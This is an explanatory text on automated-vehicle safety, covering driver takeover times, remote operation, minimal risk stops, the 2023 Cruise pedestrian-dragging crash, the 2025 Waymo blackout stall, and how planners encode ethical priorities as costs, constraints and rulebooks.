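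The 2016 Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, illustrates how disengaged a driver can become. Banks and colleagues report that the car's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey. Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing the road, and the driver died without taking any evasive action. People may not stay attentive even when an observer is in the car. Goodall describes a test-track study in which a quarter of the participants read while the car drove itself, although a researcher was present.

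A driver with nothing to do may also become drowsy. PBS reports that in research led by Wendy Ju at Stanford, people who only supervised a car became sleepy, while those who watched videos or read on a tablet stayed more alert. But looking at a tablet takes the driver's eyes off the road, and holding one delays the takeover, so the designer faces a difficult choice. Ju experienced the effect of trust herself when a self-driving car she was riding in slowly drifted out of its lane. She assumed it would correct itself, and it didn't.

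False alarms can make inattention worse. Suppose a car needs the driver's help once every 10,000 km but also issues a mistaken request every 500 km. The driver gets 20 false requests for each real one, and would probably respond more slowly over time. Goodall makes this argument about safe manoeuvres that sensors mistake for near-crashes, but he does not measure the effect.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the system wait for stronger evidence, but this also delays the warning when the danger is real, as the one-second delay in Tempe shows. The car could have started braking during that second, even without an alert. A car can begin to slow gently on weak evidence and brake harder as the evidence improves, although unnecessary slowing may annoy the drivers behind it.

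### Help from a distance

Level 4 cars have no driver to alert, but some companies employ people who can assist the cars remotely. This works well when the car has already stopped or can wait. For example, Waymo's staff can advise on how to get around a blocked lane while the car's own system keeps driving. In Aniculaesei and colleagues' tests, remote operators take control of the delivery vehicles, but they also need time to understand the scene.

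Remote operators have even less chance than a human in the car of preventing a sudden crash. Suppose sending the video to the operator and the command back to the car takes 0.3 seconds in total. If the operator is as quick as the fastest mean time in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the brakes receive the command after about one second. By then, a car at 50 km/h has travelled nearly 14 metres, and the pedestrian in the example above was only 10 metres away.

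That calculation assumes that the operator was already watching the right car and had a clear picture. An operator who looks after several cars may first have to switch to the one in trouble and work out what is happening. Cameras can miss what a person in the car would see by turning their head, and the operator cannot feel the tyres losing grip. The mobile connection may also slow down or fail. A designer can use remote help to get a car moving again after a difficult stop, but the car must handle the seconds before the stop alone.

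### Should the car give control back?

Automated test cars often have an emergency switch, sometimes a big red button, that gives control to the human. The switch raises the ethical question of whether a car that predicts a crash may return control to the person inside.

One argument for letting a human take over is that humans should have the final say over machines that can kill. The person may also understand something that the system got wrong. In Tempe, the software never identified the woman as a pedestrian, and an operator who had been watching could have braked before the system detected the danger, but only if the car allowed the operator to take control. Another argument is that passengers should be able to choose for themselves, especially if the car is about to put them at risk to protect somebody else.

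Control is of little use to a human who cannot exercise it in time. The car may have been tracking objects on every side for several seconds while the human was reading. If it stops braking to let that person decide, it can turn a survivable collision into a fatal one. Banks and colleagues discuss the concern that drivers could end up with none of the control but all of the accountability. A handover half a second before impact would put a driver in almost exactly that position, and it would tempt a manufacturer to shift responsibility to the driver.

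The measured times make the second argument much stronger when the car starts the handover. The car can keep braking while it sounds an alert, so it doesn't have to choose between them.

An override that the human starts is harder to rule out. Someone who grabs the wheel may have seen a cyclist whom the sensors missed, or may be startled. In commercial aircraft, some systems give final authority to the pilot and others give it to the machine. Regulation 157 combines these approaches for lane-keeping systems by having the car carry out the emergency manoeuvre while still letting the driver deactivate the system. Narayanan considers the reverse situation, in which a car takes control from a human driver. He proposes judging when that is morally justified with fuzzy logic, which works with degrees instead of a plain yes or no.

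A similar approach could help with overrides, because the car has to interpret the driver's input as well as the road. If the car treated a 10% press of the brake pedal as a complete takeover, a frightened driver who touched the pedal could cancel much harder automatic braking. The designer could instead have the car apply whichever braking command is stronger. Steering is more difficult because the car cannot swerve left and right at once, so someone has to decide in advance how firmly the driver must turn the wheel to override the controller.

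## Stopping safely when the system can no longer drive

When the system can no longer drive and nobody takes over, the car has to end the trip by itself. It aims for a minimal risk condition, which SAE J3016 defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Despite the name, the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense, as Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, distinguish the condition from a safe state, in which the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. For example, a car that stops just past a blind bend can be in a minimal risk condition and still be a serious danger.

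### From the fault to the stop

A fallback begins when monitoring software detects a problem, such as conflicting readings from two wheel-speed sensors or a computer that has stopped sending its regular signal. The system must then work out what the car can still do, choose a place to stop and drive there. After stopping, it applies the parking brake, switches on the hazard lights and alerts the company's staff.

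The right response depends on the cause. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons for a car to abandon its trip, including broken sensors, power failures, lost radio connections, flash ice, fog banks, roadworks and passengers who interfere with the car. A car with a failing power supply should stop soon, but a working car in fog may be safer driving slowly to the next exit than stopping where other drivers cannot see it.

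Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, listed faults by how much driving ability they left the car. The engineering consultancy Exponent reproduced the list in a crash investigation that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published.

| Degraded state | What the car has lost | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing that affects driving | Works until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Part of a safety system, at a tolerable level | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if needed, and returns for repair |
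| 3 | Some driving performance | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Part of its main driving system | Uses the backup system to slow gradually and steer clear of places such as intersections |
| 5 | All of its main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The options narrow as the fault gets worse, so the car with the least ability left also stops in the most exposed place.

The danger continues until somebody clears the car away. Kröger and Brettin describe an earlier proposal for judging whether such stops are acceptable, which considers how often cars make them, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves the situation. Multiplying these gives a rough measure:

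added risk per million miles = stops per million miles × risk per minute stopped × minutes until cleared

A company that halves the number of stops but takes twice as long to clear each one has gained nothing.

### Duplicated brakes, steering and power

The car can choose where to stop only if it can still brake and steer after the first fault. In an ordinary car, a driver can press the pedal or turn the wheel harder when power assistance fails. A driverless car needs backup hardware instead, such as a second brake actuator with its own controller, a steering motor with two separately powered sets of windings, and a second electrical supply.

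The duplicates must also fail independently of each other. Two brake controllers that share a fuse will both stop working when it blows, and two computers running the same program can produce the same error at the same moment.

Even a good backup gives a car only limited time to stop safely. Suppose a car has two independent brake channels, and each fails on average once in 100,000 hours. After one has failed, the chance of losing the other during a ten-minute drive to a safe place is about 1 in 600,000. Over an eight-hour shift, it is about 1 in 12,500. The car might feel normal to its passengers throughout, while everyone near it faces a risk they don't know about. According to Kröger and Brettin, European rules do not specify what a car should do after some partial failures, such as the loss of a backup power supply.

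### Where to stop, and who bears the risk

Stopping in the lane requires the least from a damaged car, but it puts the drivers behind at risk. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, 20 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 8 m/s². If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², they hit the stopped car at about 27 km/h. If the car in front brakes at only 3 m/s², the driver behind stops with about 15 metres to spare. But the car in front then needs 32 metres to stop instead of 12, which is worse for anyone crossing the road ahead of it.

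Brettin and colleagues report that some of them had simulated this situation for a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road, using various braking rates and reaction times. They concluded that braking in a straight line could be an unsafe fallback. After the car has stopped, the risk depends on the road. On a motorway, a driver travelling at 100 km/h with the same reaction time and brakes needs about 106 metres to stop for a stationary car in the lane.

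Pulling onto the shoulder protects the drivers behind, and usually the passengers too. The car needs working steering and a clear view of the space beside it to do this. On a city street, it may have to cross a cycle lane to pull over, which puts cyclists at risk if it makes a mistake. Passengers who get out on the shoulder may also step into traffic.

Driving on at reduced speed can be the best choice in a tunnel or on a narrow bridge. But it exposes everyone along the remaining route to a faulty car, while the passengers benefit most because they get closer to their destination. Slowing down can remove much of the added risk, as the earlier example of a car with half its braking power showed, but only if the system correctly measures how much braking power is left.

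A car with a remote driver still needs a fallback. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that reaches roadworks it cannot handle and calls a remote operator to steer it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer drive, and neither can the car's own system, because it wasn't designed to drive there. The car might hit a construction worker or brake hard in front of a lorry. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote driving only where the car can still make a suitable stop by itself, using a system built for that purpose.

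### Keeping a safe stop in reserve

In fail-safe planning, the car keeps a verified path to a stop at all times, because there may be no safe stop if it starts looking only after something goes wrong.

Suppose the car plans every half second. The planner proposes what to do in the next half second, and the software works out how the car could stop from the point it would reach. It also calculates every position other road users could occupy during that time, given stated limits on how they move. If the path to the stop stays clear of all those positions, the car carries out the proposal. Otherwise, it follows the stopping path it verified half a second earlier. The car therefore always has a verified way to stop, provided it starts with one and the assumptions hold.

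Those possible positions spread out quickly. A car travelling at 54 km/h that can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 6 m/s² could be anywhere along a 4-metre stretch after one second, and along a 16-metre stretch after two. The software only has to keep a short path to a stop clear of every such region. If it had to keep the entire trip clear, the self-driving car could never set off.

Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff developed this approach at the Technical University of Munich. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), they and their colleagues tested it on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. The car followed only safe paths, even when they paired the verifier with a planner that ignored all other road users. Recorded road users cannot react to the car, so this tested the verifier more than how traffic would respond to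 it. In a 2021 paper on fail-safe motion planning, Pek and Althoff demonstrated the method on a real vehicle and studied it in dense urban traffic. They concluded that it could greatly reduce accidents without making the car overly cautious. They used convex optimisation to find stopping paths fast enough. In this type of calculation, a solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall.

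Other researchers have used similar checks to contain software that is hard to verify in advance. In *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a supervisor built to the strictest level of the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 monitors a planner that does not meet that level. Because the supervisor checks each path while the car is driving, the planner can include machine learning and change frequently. The paper's example is an autonomous race car. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) applies the principle to a car that switches between behaviours. Each behaviour must supply a normal path and a fail-safe path, and a verifier tests the fail-safe path against the worst-case positions of everyone nearby.

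Pek and his colleagues guarantee that the car will not cause an accident while other road users obey the traffic rules. The guarantee doesn't cover a case where another driver hits a pedestrian and throws them into the car's path. The stopping path also has to suit the car's current condition, since a path verified with full brakes can't be relied on after half of them fail. If the system hasn't detected a person under the car, it can verify a path that drags them along the road.

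### How a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light in San Francisco, next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated towards the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. A pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. Koopman, who combined the timelines in Cruise's investigation, notes that the Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would leave it in time. California law requires drivers to slow down or otherwise protect a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

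She crossed into the Nissan's lane and stopped there, blocked by oncoming traffic. The Cruise software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it only checked whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and its driver fled. The impact threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, and its left front wheel ran over her.

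The car stopped 1.78 seconds after it first touched her. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over and dragged her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the car's motion. Two seconds later, the software detected that one wheel was turning out of step with the others and began a final stop, which took another three seconds. Without that detection, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

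The car was following a default that made sense for many collisions. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explained that after a crash, the company's cars would either pull over out of traffic or stay where they were, depending on what they had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. A frontal impact with a pedestrian should have kept the car still. But the pedestrian was low on the ground and mostly hidden from the lidar sensors, with only a raised leg in view. The software used the last position it had for her, which was wrong, and concluded that something had struck the car's side.

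The car was meant to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already there, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software searched for another place to stop. The dragging probably would not have happened if the software had identified the impact location correctly or if the map had been correct.

Exponent found no broken component or software fault that could have contributed, so extra brakes or computers would not have helped. After a collision, the system treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person, so it did not need to recognise her as a pedestrian. Its rule for a person in front of the car was right, but it located her incorrectly. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software detected them briefly but did not track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact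 and would not have driven on without investigating.

Exponent and Koopman disagree more about the first impact. Exponent suggested that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculations. She landed about 6.5 metres ahead of the car, and Exponent found that the car would have avoided hitting her if it had commanded braking at that moment, 0.78 seconds before contact. The car sent the command about half a second later.

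The self-driving car had much more room to stop when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. At its recorded speeds, it was about 23 metres from where it would later hit her, and even moderate braking at 3 m/s² would have stopped it in about 13 metres, allowing 0.3 seconds for the brakes to respond. Exponent's claim that a typical human driver would not have reacted in time is better supported. Koopman argues that a driver who sees a pedestrian hit in the next lane has a good reason to brake, and that designers cannot excuse a car from reacting just because somebody else started the crash.

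A short wait could have prevented the dragging. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. If it had stayed still for about three seconds after stopping, they would have been connected before it moved. In slightly delayed video, they saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet. Koopman proposes that after a crash, a car should locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it, before it moves. He repeated the case for waiting for remote confirmation in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

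Even with staff watching, the response was poor. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them. When the first responders arrived about eight minutes after the crash, they had to ask the remote staff to keep the car in place.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems, and California suspended its permits in a dispute that also concerned what the company had told regulators. NHTSA (2023) warned in its recall summary that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. Cruise said its update would have kept the car stationary in the same situation. It estimated that, without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives as many miles as Waymo's now does would have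 roughly one to ten such collisions in seven months.

### The San Francisco power outage

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have been so keen to get its cars out of the way partly because it had faced heavy criticism for robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic. On Saturday 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars caused a lot of trouble by stopping in this way.

A power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Shortly after 7 pm, Waymo suspended its service in the city, partly to give emergency workers clear access, according to Mission Local (2025). The service resumed on Sunday.

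Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. But when a car's system is uncertain, it may send remote staff a request to confirm the safest choice, and the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog built up. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller outages.

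If remote staff can answer 30 requests a minute but 40 arrive, 200 cars will be waiting after 20 minutes, and the next one will wait almost seven minutes. The waiting cars block others, which may then need help too. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system handles each car in isolation.

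Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo blamed the number of requests and didn't mention the networks, so it is unclear how much a poor connection contributed. Waymo also didn't say how many cars got stuck or for how long. The 7,000 successful crossings show that its cars could usually manage a dark signal, but the public cannot calculate a failure rate from that number alone.

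For a single car, waiting was a defensible choice. A passenger told The Drive that many people were crossing because the lights were out, and a car that waits is unlikely to hit any of them. But the waiting cars held up everyone behind them and could have delayed ambulances. An outage also undermines the usual safety calculation for stops, which assumes that faults occur one at a time and that staff clear each car before the next one stops. This one increased both the number of stops and the time needed to clear them. Axios raised the possibility that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze during an earthquake, flood or fire.

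### When to stay still

An acceptable fallback has to compare the harm that moving could do with the harm of staying, rather than follow a single default. A rule to clear the road would fail in Cruise's case, where the car moved when it should have waited. A rule to stop and ask would fail in Waymo's case, where many cars waited when they could have moved.

After hitting a person or an object it cannot identify, a car should stay still until it has accounted for everyone near it. If the software was tracking a pedestrian a second earlier and the track disappears close to the car, the system should assume that the person may be underneath. Cameras aimed at the ground beside the car, unusual resistance at a wheel and bumps during the impact can provide evidence. If they conflict, the car should wait for a human to check. If a person were trapped in only one of every hundred such collisions,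 waiting five seconds after each would block the road for a little over eight minutes in total and could spare one person from being dragged.

This rule cannot be absolute, because a car that has stopped on a railway crossing, or whose battery has caught fire, may endanger more people by staying. The system should assess both the danger of its position and the likelihood that someone is underneath. If another vehicle hit the car and the sensors have kept every pedestrian and cyclist in view, pulling onto the shoulder will often be safer than staying in traffic.

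According to Kröger and Brettin, the EU allows a fully automated vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after the system's own checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone, while ISO 23793-1 always requires human involvement. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed procedure for what should happen next, and no EU instructions for removing a car whose fault remains. They also doubt that remote operators will always get these decisions right.

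A human check makes sense after a crash in which someone may be trapped, but requests back up if working cars need a check at every intersection where the traffic lights are out. Waymo responded to the outage by giving its cars more information about regional power failures so that they can cross these intersections more decisively. This should reduce the backlog, but it also removes a precaution where pedestrians may be crossing in every direction. A company could reduce that risk by having the cars cross very slowly. It could also give priority to requests from cars that have hit someone and stop sending new cars into the affected area.

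A car's choice of where to stop has to take emergency access into account. Stopping in the lane may be harmless on a wide avenue, but on a narrow street it can block a fire engine's only route. The map can mark intersections, fire-station exits and single-lane streets as places to avoid, as long as the car doesn't depend on the map being right. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to work with its cars. First responders also need a way to move a stranded car, or keep it where it is, when the phone network is down. Swiss rules already require a driver on the spot if the automated system cannot move the car itself, but getting one there is slow, especially when hundreds of cars break down at once.

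## Setting ethical priorities as rules and costs

Planning software compares numbers, so engineers have to express each ethical priority as a quantity the software keeps low or a limit it must not exceed. That choice, and the numbers they set, can affect who gets hurt. Engineers who agree that a car should protect pedestrians before anything else can still build one that hits a pedestrian to avoid hitting another car.

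### How the software picks a path

Most planners for automated cars use some form of optimal control. The software starts from the car's current position and speed and generates possible sequences of steering, braking and acceleration commands. A model of the car predicts the path that each sequence would produce over the next few seconds. A cost function scores each path by adding up the costs at every moment along it, and the software selects the path with the lowest total. The car carries out only the first command in the chosen sequence, and a fraction of a second later the software takes new measurements and starts again.

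Engineers at Stanford University illustrate this with a cost function for following the middle of a lane:

*J* = *C*₁ Σ *e*² + *C*₂ Σ (Δ*δ*)²

Here *e* is the distance between the predicted and desired paths at each moment, Δ*δ* is the change in steering angle from one moment to the next, and Σ means the sum over all moments. The weights *C*₁ and *C*₂ set how much accuracy and smoothness matter.

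Suppose the car is half a metre off centre and the software considers three moments. A sharp correction leaves errors of 0.5, 0.1 and 0 metres but needs two steering changes of 4 degrees. A gentle correction leaves errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 metres and needs two changes of 1 degree. If *C*₁ is 1 and *C*₂ is 0.01, the sharp correction costs 0.58 and the gentle one 0.47, so the car corrects gently. If the designer lowers *C*₂ to 0.001, the costs become 0.29 and 0.45, so the car corrects sharply.

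Working controllers handle many more terms. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a research controller from TORC Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. It plans three seconds ahead in 30 steps and recalculates ten times a second. Each calculation has 304 unknowns, too many to try every combination, so the solver starts from its previous answer and adjusts it to reduce the cost.

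### Costs, constraints and ethics

Thornton's Stanford thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), supervised by the engineer Chris Gerdes, pairs consequentialism with costs and deontology with rules. A cost function weighs good and bad results against each other, as a consequentialist does, while rules act as constraints that exclude some paths whatever their other merits, as a deontologist would.

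If the designer treats a collision as a cost, a large enough gain in comfort or speed can in principle outweigh some added risk of hitting a person. If the designer makes avoiding a collision a constraint, the car steers as abruptly as necessary to avoid the person, as long as a path exists that does so. Thornton also uses virtue ethics, which judges actions by what a person of good character would do, to help set the weights. For example, a designer might give passenger comfort more weight in an automated taxi and leave more space around pedestrians in an automated ambulance.

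The Stanford engineers proposed three ranked rules for collisions, modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle, unless that is the only way to obey the first rule. It should not hit any other object, unless that is the only way to obey the first two.

To apply these rules, the software has to recognise what kind of thing is in the way, but it doesn't have to estimate injuries. But the ranking ignores how bad each collision would be. A car that follows the ranking strictly would choose a head-on crash with another vehicle at 50 km/h over bumping a cyclist at 5 km/h. Its designers accepted that the results would sometimes be worse than if the car could calculate harm, but thought the public might tolerate this for the sake of a clear rule that puts human life first.

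### A blocked lane

The Stanford engineers simulated a less dramatic conflict, in which an obstacle blocks a car's lane on a two-lane road with a shoulder. The car can stop, go left around the obstacle through the oncoming lane, or go right around it on the shoulder.

If both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops behind the obstacle and stays there. Its passengers are safe but stranded, and the car blocks more of the lane for the drivers behind. If the boundaries are soft constraints, which the car may cross at a penalty, the designer can make the penalty depend on the road. In a passing zone, a low penalty lets the car use the oncoming lane, while a strict rule against hitting vehicles makes it wait until that lane is clear. Where the car cannot see far enough ahead to pass safely, the designer can keep the penalty for entering the oncoming lane high and let the car use the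 shoulder instead. The designer can also decide whether the car may use the shoulder at speed or only after stopping and finding no other way forward.

Thornton tested such design choices with a real car on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line. The choices matter because a traffic rule that seems harmless as an absolute limit can stop a car from avoiding a crash, for example by preventing it from crossing a double yellow line to avoid a child.

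### When no path satisfies every rule

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a self-driving car that is too close to stop, and another car is approaching in the next lane. Mathematically, this dilemma is an infeasible problem, because no sequence of commands satisfies all the constraints. A solver that accepts only paths satisfying every constraint returns nothing, but the car is still moving and needs a command.

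Soft constraints provide one. In place of a fixed limit, the software requires

distance to the pedestrian ≥ required distance − *s*

where *s* is zero or more and measures the violation in metres. It then adds *w* × *s* to the cost, with a large weight *w*. With a high enough weight, *s* stays at zero whenever a suitable path exists. When none exists, the software picks the path with the cheapest violations. The car follows rules until they conflict, and from then on it weighs costs.

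In this example, path A violates the pedestrian constraint by 0.1 metres, and path B violates the vehicle constraint by 1.5 metres. The designer considers pedestrians more important and gives them a weight of 10, compared with 1 for vehicles.

| Weight on the pedestrian constraint | Cost of path A | Cost of path B | Path chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.5 | A |
| 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 | tie |
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.5 | B |

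With a weight of 10, the controller picks A and violates the pedestrian constraint, which is the more important rule. A strict ordering would pick B, which doesn't violate that constraint. Any weight above 15 would also make the controller pick B here, but no single weight is high enough for every case, because the weight needed rises as A's violation gets smaller. If the violation were only 1 centimetre, the weight would have to exceed 150, and for 1 millimetre it would have to exceed 1,500.

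Path A may also be the better choice. If the constraint begins half a metre from the pedestrian's body, path A enters that margin by 10 centimetres but touches nobody. With the same margin around the other car, path B enters it by a metre and causes a crash. Under a strict ordering, the self-driving car would take path B and crash to keep 10 centimetres of clearance from the pedestrian. The designer can prevent this by ranking the avoidance of contact with anyone above all safety margins.

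Very large weights also make the calculation harder. The solver lowers the cost in small steps, and if one term is a hundred million times steeper than another, a step small enough for the steep term barely changes the other. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so when a huge penalty is added, the small cost differences between a smooth path and a jerky one can be lost to rounding. The commands may also become erratic. With a weight of 100 million, a one-centimetre change in a pedestrian's estimated position can change the cost by a million, which may be enough to make the steering jump.

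Hajieghrary and colleagues used weights of this size. Their controller groups nine families of rules into four tiers, weighting safety at 100 million, traffic law at 100,000, comfort at 100 and efficiency at 1. They square the violations, which makes the solver more reliable but penalises small violations very little. With those weights, the controller would exceed its road-edge limit by 4 centimetres to avoid straying 1.5 metres too far from its route, although the road edge is in a higher tier. Hajieghrary and colleagues say their method favours the order of the tiers but does not guarantee it.

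The researchers tested the controller in 150 simulated scenes based on recorded traffic. It complied with 16 safety and traffic rules 93.6% of the time, almost the same as the recorded human drivers (93.7%) and slightly better than two simpler planners (91.8% and 91.5%). When the researchers gave every tier a weight of 10,000, the controller's gap with the human drivers grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Raising all four weights to 100 million widened it to 1.03 points, so the benefit came from the order of the tiers, not from high penalties.

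The controller kept to the drivable surface about 2 percentage points less often than the human drivers, mostly in the hardest scenes. The slowest calculations also came in hard scenes. The median calculation took 28 milliseconds, but one took 5.74 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel 80 metres. A time limit cut the maximum to 104 milliseconds, but in 11.9% of the calculations the solver had to return the best path it had found so far. A car with this design would therefore be most likely to act on an unfinished calculation in difficult situations. The simulator also gave the controller perfect information about its surroundings, which no real car has.

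### Keeping the order strict

Other methods compare rules by rank, so they don't need weights between ranks. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the approach used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between them. Each rule gives a path a violation score, where zero means full compliance. For a speed limit, the score might be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, it might be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that the car slows as much as possible even when it cannot avoid hitting someone.

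One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. In the example above, path B does worse on the vehicle rule but better on the higher-ranked pedestrian rule, so B is better whatever the distances are. No path is infeasible in a rulebook, because the software can score even a terrible path and compare it with the others.

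If the designer ranks every rule above or below every other, the comparison is lexicographic, like alphabetical order in a dictionary. But a rulebook can also leave two rules unranked relative to each other. For instance, the public might insist that a car get past a stationary vehicle but not care whether it crosses the lane line or passes close to the vehicle. The manufacturer can then decide.

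Censi and colleagues tested how the ranking of collisions affects the path a car's planner chooses. They simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 metres ahead of a test car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, one in each lane, both approaching slowly. They limited the car's braking to 3.5 m/s², about half of what a car can manage on dry asphalt, to make a collision unavoidable. With all collisions ranked equally, the car swerved into the other lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When collisions that would be the car's fault were ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side.

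Under the second rulebook, the car chooses a faster impact if that keeps it from being at fault. One can defend this as fair to the driver who was obeying the law, or criticise it as a way to protect the company from claims. Censi and colleagues think public regulation should set the priorities for safety and liability, following an informed debate. Their working rulebooks had about 15 rules, but they estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups.

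Finding the best path takes more computation when the rules are strictly ranked than when their costs are added together. The usual method first minimises violations of the top rule, then minimises violations of the second without increasing violations of the first, and continues down the list. Each rule adds another optimisation problem, and the car may have only a tenth of a second to solve them all.

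Strict comparison is also too sensitive, as Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*. Suppose one path scores 3.005 on the top rule and 100 on the second, while another scores 3.006 and 2. The first path wins because its top-rule score is 0.001 lower, a difference probably smaller than the sensors' error.

Their solution is to score violations in steps. In their example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. The collision rule has two levels (0 and 1), the progress rule has seven (0 to 6) and the lane rule has four (0 to 3). The software can then combine the three scores into one number, as the digits of a price combine euros and cents:

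total = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane

The lane score is always below 4, so it can't outweigh one step of progress, and the two together are always below 32. A path that briefly leaves the lane and passes the vehicle scores 0, 1 and 1, for a total of 5. A path that stays in the lane and makes little progress scores 0, 5 and 0, for a total of 20. A path that hits the vehicle has a total of at least 32. Weights work here because each rule has only a few possible scores. An ordinary solver can minimise the total.

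Choosing the size of the steps is an ethical decision. If violations of the pedestrian margin by 10 and 30 centimetres fall in the same step, the software treats them as equal and uses a lower-priority rule to choose between them. Halder and colleagues use this planner only after the normal one fails to find a path that satisfies every rule. Because the new path breaks a rule on purpose, they want a safety operator or an automated check to approve it first, and the car to perform a fail-safe manoeuvre if approval doesn't come. An operator could approve a path for a car waiting behind a broken-down truck, but a sudden crash would leave time only for the automated check.

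A planner that looks only a short way ahead can create conflicts. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car overtaking a long truck as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. The car obeys every rule within its planning horizon until it nears the sign, when it no longer has room to finish overtaking or drop back. The proposed planner reacts by moving back to the right as soon as the sensors detect the sign.

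### The duty-of-care proposal

A ranking of collisions still needs a justification. Gerdes later worked with engineers at Ford on an approach that bases its priorities on the law. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), the project began with Ford's policy of always following the law and the question of when, if ever, an automated car could ethically break it.

D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* that the car owes a duty of care to each road user and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. It may break a traffic rule only if doing so would avoid or lessen an imminent collision, no legal path would, and obeying the rule would cause greater harm. US courts accept a similar defence, called necessity, from human drivers. At all other times, the car must obey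 explicit traffic rules. Where the law leaves room for judgement, it may help traffic move if the risk is reasonable, for example by passing a double-parked vehicle.

To turn this into software, D'Amato and colleagues draw three zones around the car. In the outer zone, other road users can force the car into uncomfortable manoeuvres. The middle zone is the minimum distance that the duty of care requires, which depends on speed, road surface and the type of road user. The inner zone is contact, plus an allowance for sensor error. They call the person or thing about to enter the inner zone the imminent hazard. The planner then looks for a path in this order:

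1. It avoids the collision, keeps the duty-of-care distance to everyone and obeys traffic law.
2. It avoids the collision and obeys traffic law, but comes closer to the hazard than the duty of care normally allows.
3. It avoids the collision by breaking a traffic rule, keeps its distance from everyone else, and ends in legal driving or a safe stop.
4. It cannot avoid the collision, so it brakes and steers as hard as possible to lessen it, without coming too close to anyone else.

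Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a road with a double yellow line, too close for a self-driving car to stop. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the line and goes around the pedestrian. If another car is coming, the self-driving car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian.

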